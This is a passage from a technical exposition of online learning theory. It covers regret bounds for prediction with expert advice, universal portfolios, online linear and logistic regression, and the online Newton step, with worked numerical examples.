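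If the set of pairs is not convex, Kalnishkan and Vyugin prove that two experts are enough to make the regret grow in proportion to n. This strengthens the classification, because the set is not convex if S is negative anywhere. For example, if the loss is the square root of the absolute error, then whatever the forecaster predicts, one of the two outcomes gives it a loss of at least √0.5 ≈ 0.707. Suppose the worse outcome for the forecaster occurs in every round, and one expert always predicts 0 while the other always predicts 1. The experts' losses add up to 1 in each round, so the better expert loses at most 0.5n in total and the regret is at least 0.207n.

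| S(p) | Example | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, R(p) bounded | Square, logarithmic and Hellinger loss | About c ln N |
| Positive, R(p) unbounded | 1/p − 1 if the event happens | Unlimited, but slower than n |
| Zero at one point, otherwise positive | Absolute loss plus a fourth power | Unlimited, but slower than n |
| Zero on an interval, never negative | Absolute and quantile loss | Order √(n ln N) if losses are bounded |
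| Negative somewhere | Square root of the absolute error | Proportional to n |

### From convex to exp-concave

The conditions on a loss form a hierarchy. Every exp-concave loss is mixable, and every mixable loss has a convex set of loss pairs.

Absolute loss is convex but not mixable. For learning rates between ½ and 2, square loss is mixable but not exp-concave. Zero-one loss without randomisation has none of these three properties, because its set of loss pairs contains (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not their midpoint (½, ½).

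The set of pairs can be convex even when the loss is not a convex function of the prediction p. Kalnishkan and Vyugin give such a loss, with the same set of pairs as absolute loss. The forecaster can still achieve regret of order √n, but it may need to predict something other than the average forecast.

### The exact constant for mixable losses

The classification shows that c is the right constant in the regret bound c ln N when N is large. A theorem by Chris Watkins, which Vovk and Zhdanov prove in an appendix, shows that the bound is exact for every N. If η is the largest learning rate at which a loss is mixable, no forecaster can guarantee regret below (ln N)/η against N experts for games of every length.

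The proof turns a good method for a few experts into one for many. Suppose a forecaster could guarantee a regret of at most A against N experts. Given N² experts, it could divide them into N groups of N, apply its method within each group, and then apply it again to the N resulting forecasts, for a total regret of at most 2A. With N^m experts, m layers would guarantee at most mA, which is A/ln N times the logarithm of the number of experts. If A were below (ln N)/η, this guarantee would contradict the lower bound for large numbers of experts.

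Watkins's theorem implies a conjecture that Haussler and colleagues made about square loss. They calculated that two experts can cause a regret of at least 0.3456 in 500 rounds, and conjectured that the limit as the number of rounds grows is (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.3466.

Under logarithmic loss, a short game is enough to reach the full bound. Suppose there are eight experts. In each round, half of the experts who have been right so far predict 0 and the other half predict 1, and the outcome is whichever the forecaster considered less likely. The forecaster loses at least ln 2 in each of three rounds, while one expert loses nothing, so the regret is at least 3 ln 2 = ln 8.

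The dependence on ln N is unavoidable for any loss that allows positive regret against two experts. Haussler and colleagues show that 2^k experts can cause at least k times as much regret as two experts can, in a game k times as long.

### Accepting a multiple of the best expert's loss

Under absolute loss, a forecaster can avoid a term that grows with n if it accepts a total loss of the form

L ≤ aL* + b ln N,

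where L* is the best expert's loss and a is greater than 1. Vovk determined which pairs (a, b) are possible for all n and N. For each η, let a(η) be the smallest number, at least 1, such that some prediction always loses at most a(η) times the mix loss. Adding up the mix losses as before gives the pair

(a(η), a(η)/η).

As η varies, these pairs trace a curve. Vovk and Zhdanov use the fact that no forecaster can guarantee a pair below the curve when there are enough experts. For a mixable loss, a(η) = 1 at the largest admissible η, and the curve includes the point (1, 1/η).

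Two equally weighted experts who predict 0 and 1 determine the curve for absolute loss. The forecaster may lose 0.5 or more, while the mix loss is (1/η) ln(2/(1 + e^(−η))) for both outcomes. Dividing 0.5 by this mix loss gives

a(η) = η / (2 ln(2/(1 + e^(−η)))).

Haussler and colleagues show that this factor is also large enough for all other forecasts and weights, including when outcomes are fractions between 0 and 1. The last column of the table gives the resulting bound when the best of ten experts has a loss of 100.

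| η | a | b | Bound on the forecaster's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.026 | 10.26 | 126.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.141 | 2.28 | 119.4 |
| 1 | 1.316 | 1.32 | 134.6 |
| 2 | 1.766 | 0.88 | 178.6 |

As η approaches zero, a approaches 1 but b grows without limit. No finite b works with a = 1, which again shows that absolute loss does not allow constant regret.

### When regret can still be small

The lower bounds concern the worst case, and the coin-flip construction needs experts who are wrong about half the time. When the forecaster knows the best expert's loss L* in advance, absolute loss allows a tighter bound than the general √(2L* ln N) + ln N. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that the regret is at most

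√(L* ln N) + ½ log₂ N.

With L* = 100 and ten experts, this bound is 16.8 for any number of rounds. With L* = n/2, the first term becomes √((n/2) ln N), the same as in the coin-flip bound. A forecaster who doesn't know L* can start with a low guess and double it when necessary, which increases the bound by only a small constant factor.

Regret can also be small when the outcomes are random and one expert is clearly better than the others. Suppose each outcome is 1 with probability 0.8, independently of the rest, and two experts always predict 0 and 1. Under absolute loss, the expert who predicts 1 is better by 0.6 per round on average. If the forecaster averages the forecasts with η = ln 2, the ratio of the worse expert's weight to the better one's halves after a 1 and doubles after a 0. Its expected value is multiplied by 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 in each round. The forecaster's expected loss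 therefore exceeds the better expert's by at most

0.6 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 3,

even in a game that never ends.

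## Competing with every constant, mixture or linear predictor

Against a finite set of experts, the forecaster's regret can stop growing once it has found the best expert. With a continuum of experts, the search never ends, because there are always closer rivals to tell apart. Suppose the experts are all the constant forecasts for a coin with unknown bias. After t flips, the forecaster can estimate the best constant only to within about 1/√t. Under square loss, an error of that size adds about (1/√t)² = 1/t to the regret in the next round. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n lies between ln n and 1 + ln n, so the regret grows like ln n.

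### Following the best constant so far

The simplest way to compete with constants is to predict the constant with the smallest total loss so far. Under square loss, this is the mean of the past outcomes. Suppose predictions and outcomes are points in a unit ball of any dimension, the loss is the squared distance between them, and the first prediction is the centre.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi bound the regret by introducing an imaginary forecaster that sees each outcome before predicting. In round t it predicts p*_t, the best constant for rounds 1 to t, while the real forecaster predicts p_t, the best constant for rounds 1 to t − 1.

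By induction, the imaginary forecaster's total loss is never more than that of the best constant. Suppose this holds after n − 1 rounds. Then its loss on those rounds is at most that of any constant, including p*_n, the best constant over the first n rounds. In round n it predicts p*_n, so its total loss after n rounds is still at most that of p*_n.

The regret is therefore at most the sum of the differences ℓ(p_t, y_t) − ℓ(p*_t, y_t). The new outcome moves the mean by (y_t − p_t)/t, a distance of at most 2/t, and the slope of the loss is at most 4 in the ball. Each difference is at most 8/t, so

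regret ≤ 8(1 + ln n).

For n = 10,000 this is 81.7, which is much too high. When outcome y_t arrives, the smallest total loss of any constant rises by (1 − 1/t)|y_t − p_t|², and the forecaster loses |y_t − p_t|². The regret is thus exactly

|y₁ − p₁|² + |y₂ − p₂|²/2 + … + |y_n − p_n|²/n.

If the outcomes alternate between 1 and −1, the mean stays near 0, almost every error is close to 1, and the regret after 10,000 rounds is 11.7. *Relative Loss Bounds for On-Line Density Estimation with the Exponential Family* (Azoury and Warmuth, 2001) proves an upper bound of 3 + ln(n − 1), or 12.2 here. (The paper uses half the square loss, so its constants are doubled here.) It also shows that dividing the sum of the past outcomes by t instead of t − 1 in round t lowers the bound to 1 + ln n, or 10.2. This moves each prediction towards 0, as if there had been one extra outcome of 0.

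### Strongly curved losses

The same argument works for any loss whose curvature is at least λ > 0 in every direction and whose slope is at most G. After t rounds, the total loss has curvature at least λt, so a constant at distance r from the minimizer has a total loss at least λtr²/2 above the minimum.

Let r be the distance between p_t and p*_t. Over the first t − 1 rounds p_t was the best constant, so p*_t can only have gained on it in round t, by at most Gr. Hence λtr²/2 ≤ Gr, which gives r ≤ 2G/(λt). The loss changes by at most Gr over that distance, and adding up the rounds gives

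regret ≤ (2G²/λ)(1 + ln n).

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi get a factor of 4 instead of 2 because they bound the movement less tightly. Since such a loss is exp-concave with η = λ/G², the bound can also be written as (2/η)(1 + ln n).

Without curvature, the best constant can change abruptly from one round to the next. Under absolute loss with outcomes 0 and 1, all constants from 0 to 1 are tied whenever the two outcomes have occurred equally often. Suppose a forecaster always predicts the best constant so far. At each tie, an opponent picks the outcome further from the forecaster's prediction, so the forecaster loses at least ½. That outcome is now the best constant, so the forecaster predicts it next, and the opponent picks the other one, for a loss of 1. In every two rounds the forecaster loses at least 1.5 and each constant loses 1, so the regret after n rounds is at least n/4.

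Following the leader can also fail under square loss if the set of experts has gaps. If the only experts are the constants 0 and 1, the forecaster can be wrong in every round, as under zero-one loss, and its regret after n rounds is then at least n/2. The rule works when the experts are all the constants because the leader then moves only a short distance each round.

### The best possible strategy for constants

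Takimoto and Warmuth, in *The Minimax Strategy for Gaussian Density Estimation*, solve the game with square loss in a ball exactly, for a forecaster who knows n in advance. The optimal prediction in round t is γ_t times the sum of the past outcomes, where

γ_n = 1/n and γ_(t−1) = γ_t + γ_t².

The factor γ_t is smaller than the ordinary mean's 1/(t − 1). In a long game, the difference is large at the start and slight later. For n = 10,000, γ₂ is about 0.11, compared with 1 for the ordinary mean. For n = 3, the factors are γ₃ = 0.333, γ₂ = 0.444 and γ₁ = 0.642. If the outcomes are 1, 1, 1, the forecaster predicts 0, 0.444 and 0.667 and has a loss of 1.42. The best constant has zero loss, so the regret is 1.42. If the outcomes are 1, −1, 1, the forecaster predicts 0, 0.444 and 0 and has a loss of 4.09. The best constant, 1/3, has a loss of 2.67, so the regret is again 1.42.

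This holds in general, because the regret of the optimal strategy is exactly γ₁|y₁|² + … + γ_n|y_n|². Every sequence of points on the surface of the ball gives the same regret. Takimoto and Warmuth also show that an opponent who only ever chooses between two opposite points can force at least this much on any other forecaster. The minimax regret in the unit ball is therefore

γ₁ + … + γ_n = ln n − ln ln n + o(1),

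where o(1) vanishes as n grows. Takimoto and Warmuth state half this value because they halve the loss. In a ball of radius X, the regret is X² times as large, although the forecaster doesn't need to know X. For n = 10,000 the recurrence gives about 7.3. Predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1 form a ball of radius ½, so the figure for them is about 1.8.

The saving of ln ln n is small, and it seems to depend on knowing the number of rounds n in advance. If the forecaster instead predicts the mean of the past outcomes and a fixed number of imaginary outcomes at the centre, an opponent can force a regret of ln n − O(1), even if the forecaster chooses that number based on n. Takimoto and Warmuth conjecture that no forecaster can do better when n is unknown.

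None of these bounds depends on the dimension. The earlier estimate of c × (d/2) ln n for d parameters is right for d = 1, where c = ½ on the interval from 0 to 1 and the regret is about ¼ ln n, but it does not apply to a ball in higher dimensions. The coordinates of an outcome in a ball share a total squared length of at most 1, so a large error in one coordinate leaves little room for errors in the others. If each coordinate could range from −1 to 1 independently, the squared length could reach d, and the regret would be d times as large.

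### Averaging over all mixtures

The best mixture of several experts can do much better than the best single expert. If one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the outcomes alternate, each expert loses n/2 under square loss, but an equal mixture of the two loses only n/4.

A mixture is a list of fractions q = (q₁, …, q_N) that add up to 1, and it predicts q₁f₁ + … + q_N f_N in every round. The set of all such lists is a simplex, which is a line segment for two experts and a triangle for three, with the original experts at its corners. To compete with every mixture, the forecaster gives them all equal starting weight, multiplies the weight of q by exp(−η × q's loss) after each round, and predicts the weighted average of their predictions.

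Exp-concavity works for integrals as well as sums, so the earlier proof still gives

L ≤ −(1/η) ln(average of exp(−ηL_q) over the simplex),

where L_q is the total loss of mixture q. With finitely many experts, the best one alone accounted for a fraction 1/N of the starting weight. A single point of a continuum has no weight, so the proof has to find a whole region of mixtures that are nearly as good as the best.

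Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi find this region by shrinking the simplex around the best mixture, q*. For some δ between 0 and 1, consider all mixtures of the form (1 − δ)q* + δq′, where q′ can be any mixture. If losses lie between 0 and 1, convexity implies that the total loss of each is at most

(1 − δ)L* + δn ≤ L* + δn,

where L* is the total loss of q*. The simplex has N − 1 dimensions, so this small copy takes up a fraction δ^(N−1) of it, which is at least δ^N. The average above is therefore at least δ^N exp(−η(L* + δn)), and

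L − L* ≤ (N/η) ln(1/δ) + δn.

A small δ keeps the copy close to the best mixture but gives it little weight. The best compromise is δ = N/(ηn), provided this is at most 1, and the regret against all mixtures is then at most

(N/η) ln(eηn/N).

For square loss with η = ½, ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 20 × (1 + ln 500) = 144, whereas the bound against the best single expert is 4.6. Each tenfold increase in n adds 46 to the first bound.

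The leading constant is about twice the grid estimate because the proof uses a resolution of 1/n, as did the grid that relied only on a bound on the slope. For a smooth loss, 1/√n is often enough.

### Universal portfolios

Cover's universal portfolio applies this method to the investment loss −ln(r·w), which allows η = 1. As before, r lists the day's price factors and w gives the fraction of money in each asset, so the investor's wealth is multiplied by r·w.

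The experts are the constantly rebalanced portfolios, each of which trades every day to keep fixed fractions w of its money in the assets. Rebalancing can make money even when no asset ends higher than it started. Suppose a stock alternately doubles and halves in price, while cash keeps its value. After 20 days, both assets are worth what they were at the start. A portfolio rebalanced daily to half stock and half cash multiplies its money by 1.5 one day and 0.75 the next, so after 20 days it has 1.125¹⁰ ≈ 3.25 times what it started with.

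The universal portfolio holds the average of all these lists of fractions, each weighted by the wealth it would have earned so far. Because exp(−ℓ) is linear in w, the one-step inequality is an equality. The final wealth is therefore exactly the average of the final wealths of all constantly rebalanced portfolios, as if the investor had divided the money equally among them at the start and left it there. In the example this average is 2.34, so the regret is ln(3.25/2.34) = 0.33.

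The loss here is unbounded, but the shrinking argument needs only a small change. Whatever the prices do, the portfolio (1 − δ)q* + δq′ earns at least 1 − δ times the return of q* each day. With δ = 1/(n + 1), it keeps at least a fraction 1/e of the wealth of q* over n days, so the regret is at most (N − 1) ln(n + 1) + 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the bound without the extra 1. They also show that a starting distribution with more weight near the edges of the simplex reduces the regret to

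((N − 1)/2) ln n + a constant that depends on N.

The minimax regret has the same form with a smaller constant.

The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the number of assets. With ten assets and ten years of daily trading (2,500 days), the leading term is 4.5 ln 2,500 = 35.2, or 1.4% a day. Few markets offer enough gain from rebalancing to offset that. The analysis also ignores trading costs.

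### What exact averaging costs

The universal portfolio requires an integral over a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, and the cost of computing it directly grows exponentially with N. Kalai and Vempala replaced the integral with random sampling, which takes polynomial time but is still too slow for large N. (The online Newton step, a gradient-based method, keeps the regret logarithmic at a cost of at least order N² per round.)

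Faster methods do not achieve logarithmic regret. The exponentiated gradient method keeps one weight per asset and multiplies it each day by exp(ηrᵢ/(r·w)), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If all price factors lie between c and C, its regret is at most (C/c)√((n/2) ln N). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that its regret can grow as √n even with two assets. In their example, one asset keeps its value and the other halves every day. With η of order 1/√n, the method takes about √n days to move its money out of the falling asset.

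The ratio C/c is a problem when returns, or experts' probabilities, can be close to zero. Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, remove it with a different update. They consider mixtures of experts under logarithmic loss, which is the same problem with probabilities in place of price factors. If expert i gave probability pᵢ to the outcome and the forecaster gave it M, the new weight is

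wᵢ × (1 − η + ηpᵢ/M), with η between 0 and 1.

At η = 1 this update is Bayes' rule, which competes well with the best single expert but soon puts nearly all its weight on that expert, even when a mixture would do better. A smaller η slows this shift, because in one round no weight can rise by more than η or lose more than a fraction η of its value.

Suppose expert A has 99% of the weight and expert B has 1%. A gives the next outcome a probability of 0.001 and B gives it 0.9, so the mixture's probability M is about 0.01. With η = 0.1, exponentiated gradient raises B's weight to 98.8% in one round, while Soft-Bayes raises it to 9.9%. Orseau and colleagues prove that this instability can make the regret of exponentiated gradient grow almost in proportion to n.

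| Method | Regret against all mixtures | Work per round |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averaging | ((N − 1)/2) ln n + constant | exponential in N if computed directly |
| Exponentiated gradient | (C/c)√((n/2) ln N) | proportional to N |
| Soft-Bayes | order √(nN ln N) | proportional to N |

For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, (9/2) ln n is 41, while √(nN ln N) is 480 before any constant factor.

### Linear regression

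In linear regression, each round begins with an input x_t, a list of d measurements such as today's pressure and humidity. Every list u of d real coefficients is an expert that predicts u·x_t, and the loss is square loss.

A standard method, ridge regression, predicts with the u that minimizes

a|u|² + (u·x₁ − y₁)² + … + (u·x_(t−1) − y_(t−1))²,

where the first term, with a > 0, discourages large coefficients. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster adds (u·x_t)² to this sum before minimizing. The extra term is the loss that u would have in the current round if the outcome were 0. To compute the prediction, let

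A_t = aI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_t x_tᵀ

b_t = y₁x₁ + … + y_t x_t,

where I is the identity matrix. The forecaster predicts

p_t = x_tᵀ A_t⁻¹ b_(t−1),

and adds y_t x_t to b when the outcome arrives. Updating the inverse matrix instead of recomputing it takes of order d² operations per round.

Ridge regression predicts r_t = x_tᵀ A_(t−1)⁻¹ b_(t−1), with the older matrix. The two predictions are related by

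p_t = r_t/(1 + h_t), where h_t = x_tᵀ A_(t−1)⁻¹ x_t.

The number h_t is large when the current input is unlike the earlier ones, so the forecaster moves its prediction towards zero when it has seen few similar inputs. Suppose each input is a single number, a = 1, and the first input and outcome are both 1. Ridge regression then has a coefficient of ½. If the next input is 100, it predicts 50 and loses 2,601 if the outcome is −1. The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster predicts 0.01 and loses 1.02.

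### Why the current input helps

Let V_t be the smallest value of a|u|² plus u's total loss after t rounds. By the algebra of least squares,

V_t − V_(t−1) = (y_t − r_t)²/(1 + h_t).

Subtracting this from each forecaster's loss in the round gives the amount by which it falls behind:

- ridge regression: (y_t − r_t)² × h_t/(1 + h_t)
- Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth: y_t² × h_t/(1 + h_t) − r_t² × h_t/(1 + h_t)²

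Each round adds to ridge regression's regret in proportion to its squared error, which can be very large when it extrapolates. For the other forecaster, the added regret is at most proportional to y_t². If all outcomes lie between −Y and Y, it is at most Y² × h_t/(1 + h_t), however extreme r_t is.

It remains to add up the fractions h_t/(1 + h_t). Each is at most ln(1 + h_t), and 1 + h_t is the factor by which the determinant of A grows in round t. The sum is therefore at most the logarithm of det A_n/det A₀. If no input is longer than X, that logarithm is at most d ln(1 + nX²/(ad)), so for every u

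L ≤ L_u + a|u|² + dY² ln(1 + nX²/(ad)).

With ten measurements, 10,000 rounds and a = X = Y = 1, the last term is 69.1. The leading term, dY² ln n, matches the grid estimate c × (d/2) ln n, because the aggregating forecaster's constant is c = 2Y² for outcomes between −Y and Y. The bound is weak against experts with very large coefficients because it includes the term a|u|². Choosing a smaller a reduces this term and increases the logarithm only slowly.

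Ridge regression also has logarithmic regret if its predictions stay between −Y and Y. But its errors can still be as large as 2Y, and the constant in Azoury and Warmuth's bound for it is four times as large.

Chernov and Zhdanov (2014) also derive the same forecaster in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, by running the aggregating forecaster over all lists of coefficients, with starting weights that follow a normal distribution centred at zero. Under square loss the weights continue to follow a normal distribution, so the integrals over the coefficients have exact formulas. For outcomes between Y₁ and Y₂, their version uses the midpoint (Y₁ + Y₂)/2 instead of 0 as the guess for the current outcome.

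Chernov and Zhdanov also extend the method to families of functions with infinitely many parameters, using kernels, which measure the similarity of two inputs. The determinant can then grow much faster, and their general bound is of order √n.

### Lower bounds

No forecaster can improve on the leading term dY² ln n for linear regression. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that for every ε > 0 and every forecaster, there are inputs of length 1 and outcomes between −Y and Y for which the regret is at least about (d − ε)Y² ln n when n is large. This holds even after allowing for a penalty on |u|².

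For d = 1, the input is always 1, so the experts are constants. An opponent draws a coin's bias from a distribution concentrated near ½, and the outcomes are flips of that coin, with values 0 and 1. (Subtracting ½ from them gives Y = ½.) After t flips, the forecaster's best estimate of the bias is close to the observed fraction of ones, with an expected squared error of about 1/(4t). These errors add up to about ¼ ln n, which is Y² ln n. The best constant in hindsight does at least as well as the true bias, so the regret is at least about this large.

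For larger d, the inputs can cycle through d orthogonal unit vectors, so each coefficient has its own coin and its own n/d rounds. The total regret is about dY² ln(n/d), whose leading term is dY² ln n when n is large.

The case d = 1 also shows that regret of order ln n is unavoidable when competing with constants under square loss. For mixtures under the loss −ln(r·w), the minimax regret of the universal portfolio problem shows that regret of ((N − 1)/2) ln n is unavoidable. The same holds for mixtures of probability forecasts under logarithmic loss.

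The general bound (N/η) ln(eηn/N) is not tight for every exp-concave loss and every set of experts. If each of the N experts always predicts its own fixed point in the unit ball, every mixture of them also predicts a fixed point. Under square loss, the shrunken running mean then has regret at most 1 + ln n, regardless of N.

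## The online Newton step and losses curved along the gradient

Exact averaging over a continuum of experts can take time of order n²⁴, according to *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization*. The online Newton step needs only one gradient and one matrix update per round, and its regret is still of order d ln n.

### Losses that change from round to round

So far the loss has been a fixed function of a prediction and an outcome. For a forecaster with d parameters, it is more convenient to treat the loss as a function of the parameters that changes every round. In round t the forecaster chooses a vector w_t from a convex set K, then sees a convex function ℓ_t and incurs the loss ℓ_t(w_t). Every vector u in K is an expert, with loss ℓ_t(u). Researchers call this setting online convex optimization.

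In linear regression, for example, the loss ℓ_t(w) = (w·x_t − y_t)² changes with each round because the input x_t and the outcome y_t change. In this setting the forecaster chooses w_t before it sees x_t, whereas the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster uses x_t to choose its coefficients.

Let D be the largest distance between two points of K, let g_t be the gradient of ℓ_t at w_t, and let G be the greatest length a gradient can have.

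### The gradient-direction inequality

A convex loss lies above its tangents. If g is the gradient at w, this means that for every u in K

ℓ(w) − ℓ(u) ≤ s, where s = g·(w − u).

For a linear loss the two sides are equal, and linear losses can force regret of order √n. If the loss is η-exp-concave, the bound improves to

ℓ(w) − ℓ(u) ≤ s − (γ/2)s², where γ = ½ min(1/(DG), η).

To prove this, note that 2γ ≤ η, so exp(−2γℓ) is concave and lies below its own tangent at w:

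exp(−2γℓ(u)) ≤ exp(−2γℓ(w)) (1 + 2γs).

Taking logarithms gives

ℓ(w) − ℓ(u) ≤ (1/(2γ)) ln(1 + 2γs).

Since s lies between −GD and GD, 2γs lies between −1 and 1. For x in that range, ln(1 + x) ≤ x − x²/4, and substituting x = 2γs finishes the proof.

The inequality bounds the loss from below by a quadratic that curves along the gradient and is flat in every direction perpendicular to it. An exp-concave loss may also be flat in those directions, so no inequality of this kind can guarantee curvature there.

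The proof requires a bounded set K because ln(1 + x) keeps rising while x − x²/4 eventually falls below zero. For example, the loss −ln(1 + w) for w ≥ 0 is exp-concave with η = 1 and has a slope of at most 1 in absolute value. If the forecaster is at w = 0 and an expert is at u = 200, then s = 200 and the difference in loss is ln 201 ≈ 5.3. With γ = 0.01, the inequality would bound this difference by 200 − 200 = 0. With a smaller γ, the inequality still fails, but at a larger u.

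Square loss is an exception because (w·x − y)² is quadratic in w along the direction x. If the forecaster's own errors are at most B, the inequality holds with γ = 1/(2B²), however large K is.

### The algorithm

*Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization*, by Hazan, Kalai and colleagues, introduced the method, and Hazan, Agarwal and Kale published the full version in 2007. The original constant had 1/(4DG) instead of 1/(DG). In the usual form today, the forecaster starts at w₁ = 0, which must lie in K, with the matrix A₀ = aI for some a > 0. Each round then goes as follows.

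1. Play w_t and observe the gradient g_t.
2. Add its outer product to the matrix: A_t = A_(t−1) + g_t g_tᵀ.
3. Move to v = w_t − (1/γ) A_t⁻¹ g_t.
4. If v is outside K, project it back: let w_(t+1) be the point w of K that minimizes (w − v)ᵀA_t(w − v). Otherwise let w_(t+1) = v.

The matrix A_t records how much gradient the forecaster has seen in each direction. Suppose d = 2, a = 1, and the first 99 gradients were all (1, 0). If the next gradient is (1, 1), then A_t⁻¹g_t = (0.005, 0.498). The forecaster moves a hundred times as far along the second coordinate as along the first, because the earlier gradients taught it nothing about the second.

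Newton's method in ordinary optimization multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. The online Newton step uses γA_t in place of that matrix. Apart from its starting term, γA_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the sum of the parabolas so far, and the forecaster can compute it from gradients alone. Hazan and colleagues prove that their version of the algorithm is equivalent to following the leader with each past loss replaced by its parabola.

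### Why the regret is logarithmic

Fix an expert u and let s_t = g_t·(w_t − u). Measure the squared distance from the forecaster to u by

Q_t = (w_t − u)ᵀA_(t−1)(w_t − u).

Projection onto K cannot increase the distance to u in the norm it uses, because u is in K. Expanding the square in step 3 therefore gives

Q_(t+1) ≤ (w_t − u)ᵀA_t(w_t − u) − (2/γ)s_t + (1/γ²) g_tᵀA_t⁻¹g_t.

The first term on the right equals Q_t + s_t², since A_t exceeds A_(t−1) by g_t g_tᵀ. Rearranging,

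s_t − (γ/2)s_t² ≤ (γ/2)(Q_t − Q_(t+1)) + (1/(2γ)) g_tᵀA_t⁻¹g_t.

The gradient-direction inequality implies that the left-hand side is at least the regret in round t. The matrix was chosen so that the curvature of the loss offsets the extra s_t² that adding g_t g_tᵀ creates in the distance.

When we add up the rounds, the distances cancel except for the first, Q₁ = a|u|². The remaining terms are the same sum as in linear regression, with gradients in place of inputs, so the logarithm of det A_n/det A₀ again bounds them, and it is at most d ln(1 + nG²/(ad)). Hence

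regret ≤ (d/(2γ)) ln(1 + nG²/(ad)) + (γa/2)|u|².

For example, let K be a ball of diameter 1 centered at 0 in ten dimensions, with G = 1 and η = ½, so that γ = ¼. With a = 640, the bound is 39 after 10,000 rounds and 121 after a million.

### What gradient descent can do

Online gradient descent keeps no matrix and moves from w_t to w_t − c_t g_t, for some step size c_t, then to the nearest point of K. In the example above, a constant step size gives regret of at most 50 after 10,000 rounds and 500 after a million. The bound for the online Newton step is only slightly smaller after 10,000 rounds, but it is a quarter as large after a million.

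Gradient descent achieves logarithmic regret if the loss is λ-strongly convex. The forecaster then has a stronger inequality,

ℓ_t(w_t) − ℓ_t(u) ≤ s_t − (λ/2)|w_t − u|²,

which gives credit for distance in every direction. Expanding the square as before, with step size c_t = 1/(λt), gives

s_t ≤ (λt/2)(|w_t − u|² − |w_(t+1) − u|²) + G²/(2λt).

After subtracting the credit, the distance terms become (λ/2)((t − 1)|w_t − u|² − t|w_(t+1) − u|²). Their sum is never positive, so

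regret ≤ (G²/(2λ))(1 + ln n).

(Hazan and colleagues print ln(n + 1) instead of 1 + ln n, which is too small. In a single round with loss (λ/2)(w − y)² on the interval from 0 to 1, the regret can reach G²/(2λ).)

This bound has no factor of d, and each round takes time proportional to d. Under exp-concavity alone the argument fails, because the negative quadratic term in the regret bound depends only on the component of w_t − u along the gradient, while the analysis of gradient descent needs to cancel a term that depends on the whole distance.

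### Cutting the running time

The online Newton step can update the inverse matrix in about d² operations. The projection in step 4 is slower, taking on the order of d³ operations in practice even when K is a ball. In the worst case, the forecaster has to project in almost every round.

*A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* introduced a variant called LightONS in December 2025 that postpones most projections. Suppose K fits in a ball of radius D/2 around 0. LightONS lets its internal point wander outside K and projects only when the point leaves a ball twice as large. After each projection, the point has to travel at least D/2 before it can trigger another. The total length of all n steps is at most (1/γ)√(dn/a), so there are at most

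(2/(γD))√(dn/a)

projections. In the ten-dimensional example, this is at most 1,000 projections in a million rounds.

The forecaster must play points in K, so when an iterate of LightONS falls outside K, the algorithm plays the nearest point of K in Euclidean distance, which is quick to find when K is a ball. It also corrects the gradient in these rounds, so that the regret of the points it plays is no greater than the bound for the iterates. This bound has the same form as the one for the online Newton step.

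For a ball, the total running time falls from order d²n + d³n ln n to order d²n + d³√(n ln n). With d = 100 and a million rounds, this is about a thousandfold reduction, from 1.4 × 10¹³ to 1.4 × 10¹⁰, ignoring constants. A 2023 method by Mhammedi and Gatmiry is nearly as fast, but the leading constant in its regret bound can be about 25 times as large.

### Logistic loss

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no label y, coded as 1 or −1, from an input x. A vector w gives the score z = w·x, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability for y = 1. The logistic loss is the logarithmic loss of that probability:

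ℓ(w) = ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)).

For the logistic loss with label y = ±1 and score z, the second derivative in z divided by the squared first derivative is e^(yz). If scores lie between −B and B, the smallest value of this ratio is e^(−B), so the loss is exp-concave in w only for η up to e^(−B). The ratio is smallest when the forecaster is confident and wrong, because there the loss is almost linear in the score, with a slope near 1 in size.

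The constant in the regret bound therefore grows like e^B. At B = 10, where the most confident forecasts are 0.99995 and 0.00005, e^B is about 22,000. The online Newton step guarantees regret of order d e^B ln n, which is about two million for d = 10 and n = 10,000. Always predicting ½ gives a total loss of only 6,931. Gradient descent guarantees regret of order B√n, which is 1,000 for the same values. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) note in *Logistic Regression* that the Newton bound is better only when B is well below ½ ln n.

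Hazan, Koren and Levy proved in 2014 that once B is of order ln n, any proper algorithm can suffer regret of order √n, so a better analysis would not help. A proper algorithm commits to a single w_t in the allowed ball before each round and predicts σ(w_t·x_t).

### Mixing probabilities instead of scores

The obstacle disappears if the forecaster can see x_t first and then announce any probability. Foster and colleagues observe that logistic loss is 1-mixable whatever the range of the scores, so they use the weighted average forecaster with η = 1. Each w in the ball is an expert that forecasts the probability σ(w·x_t).

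Suppose one vector with 90% of the weight gives a score of 10, and another with 10% gives −10. The average score is 8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9997. The average probability is 0.90. If the label turns out to be −1, a forecaster that averages scores loses 8.0, while one that averages probabilities loses 2.3.

No fixed w reproduces the mixture's probabilities for all inputs, although in any one round some w would give the probability 0.90. The forecaster therefore predicts from outside the class of linear rules it competes with. Such forecasters are called improper.

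Foster and colleagues prove regret of order d ln(Bn), so the dependence on B drops from e^B to ln B. They also show that the factor ln B cannot be removed for most values of B. Kakade and Ng had analysed the same kind of mixture in 2005, with starting weights that follow a normal distribution. If that distribution has variance B² in each coordinate and inputs have length at most 1, their analysis gives

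regret ≤ ½ + (d/2) ln(1 + nB²/(4d)),

which is 51 in the example.

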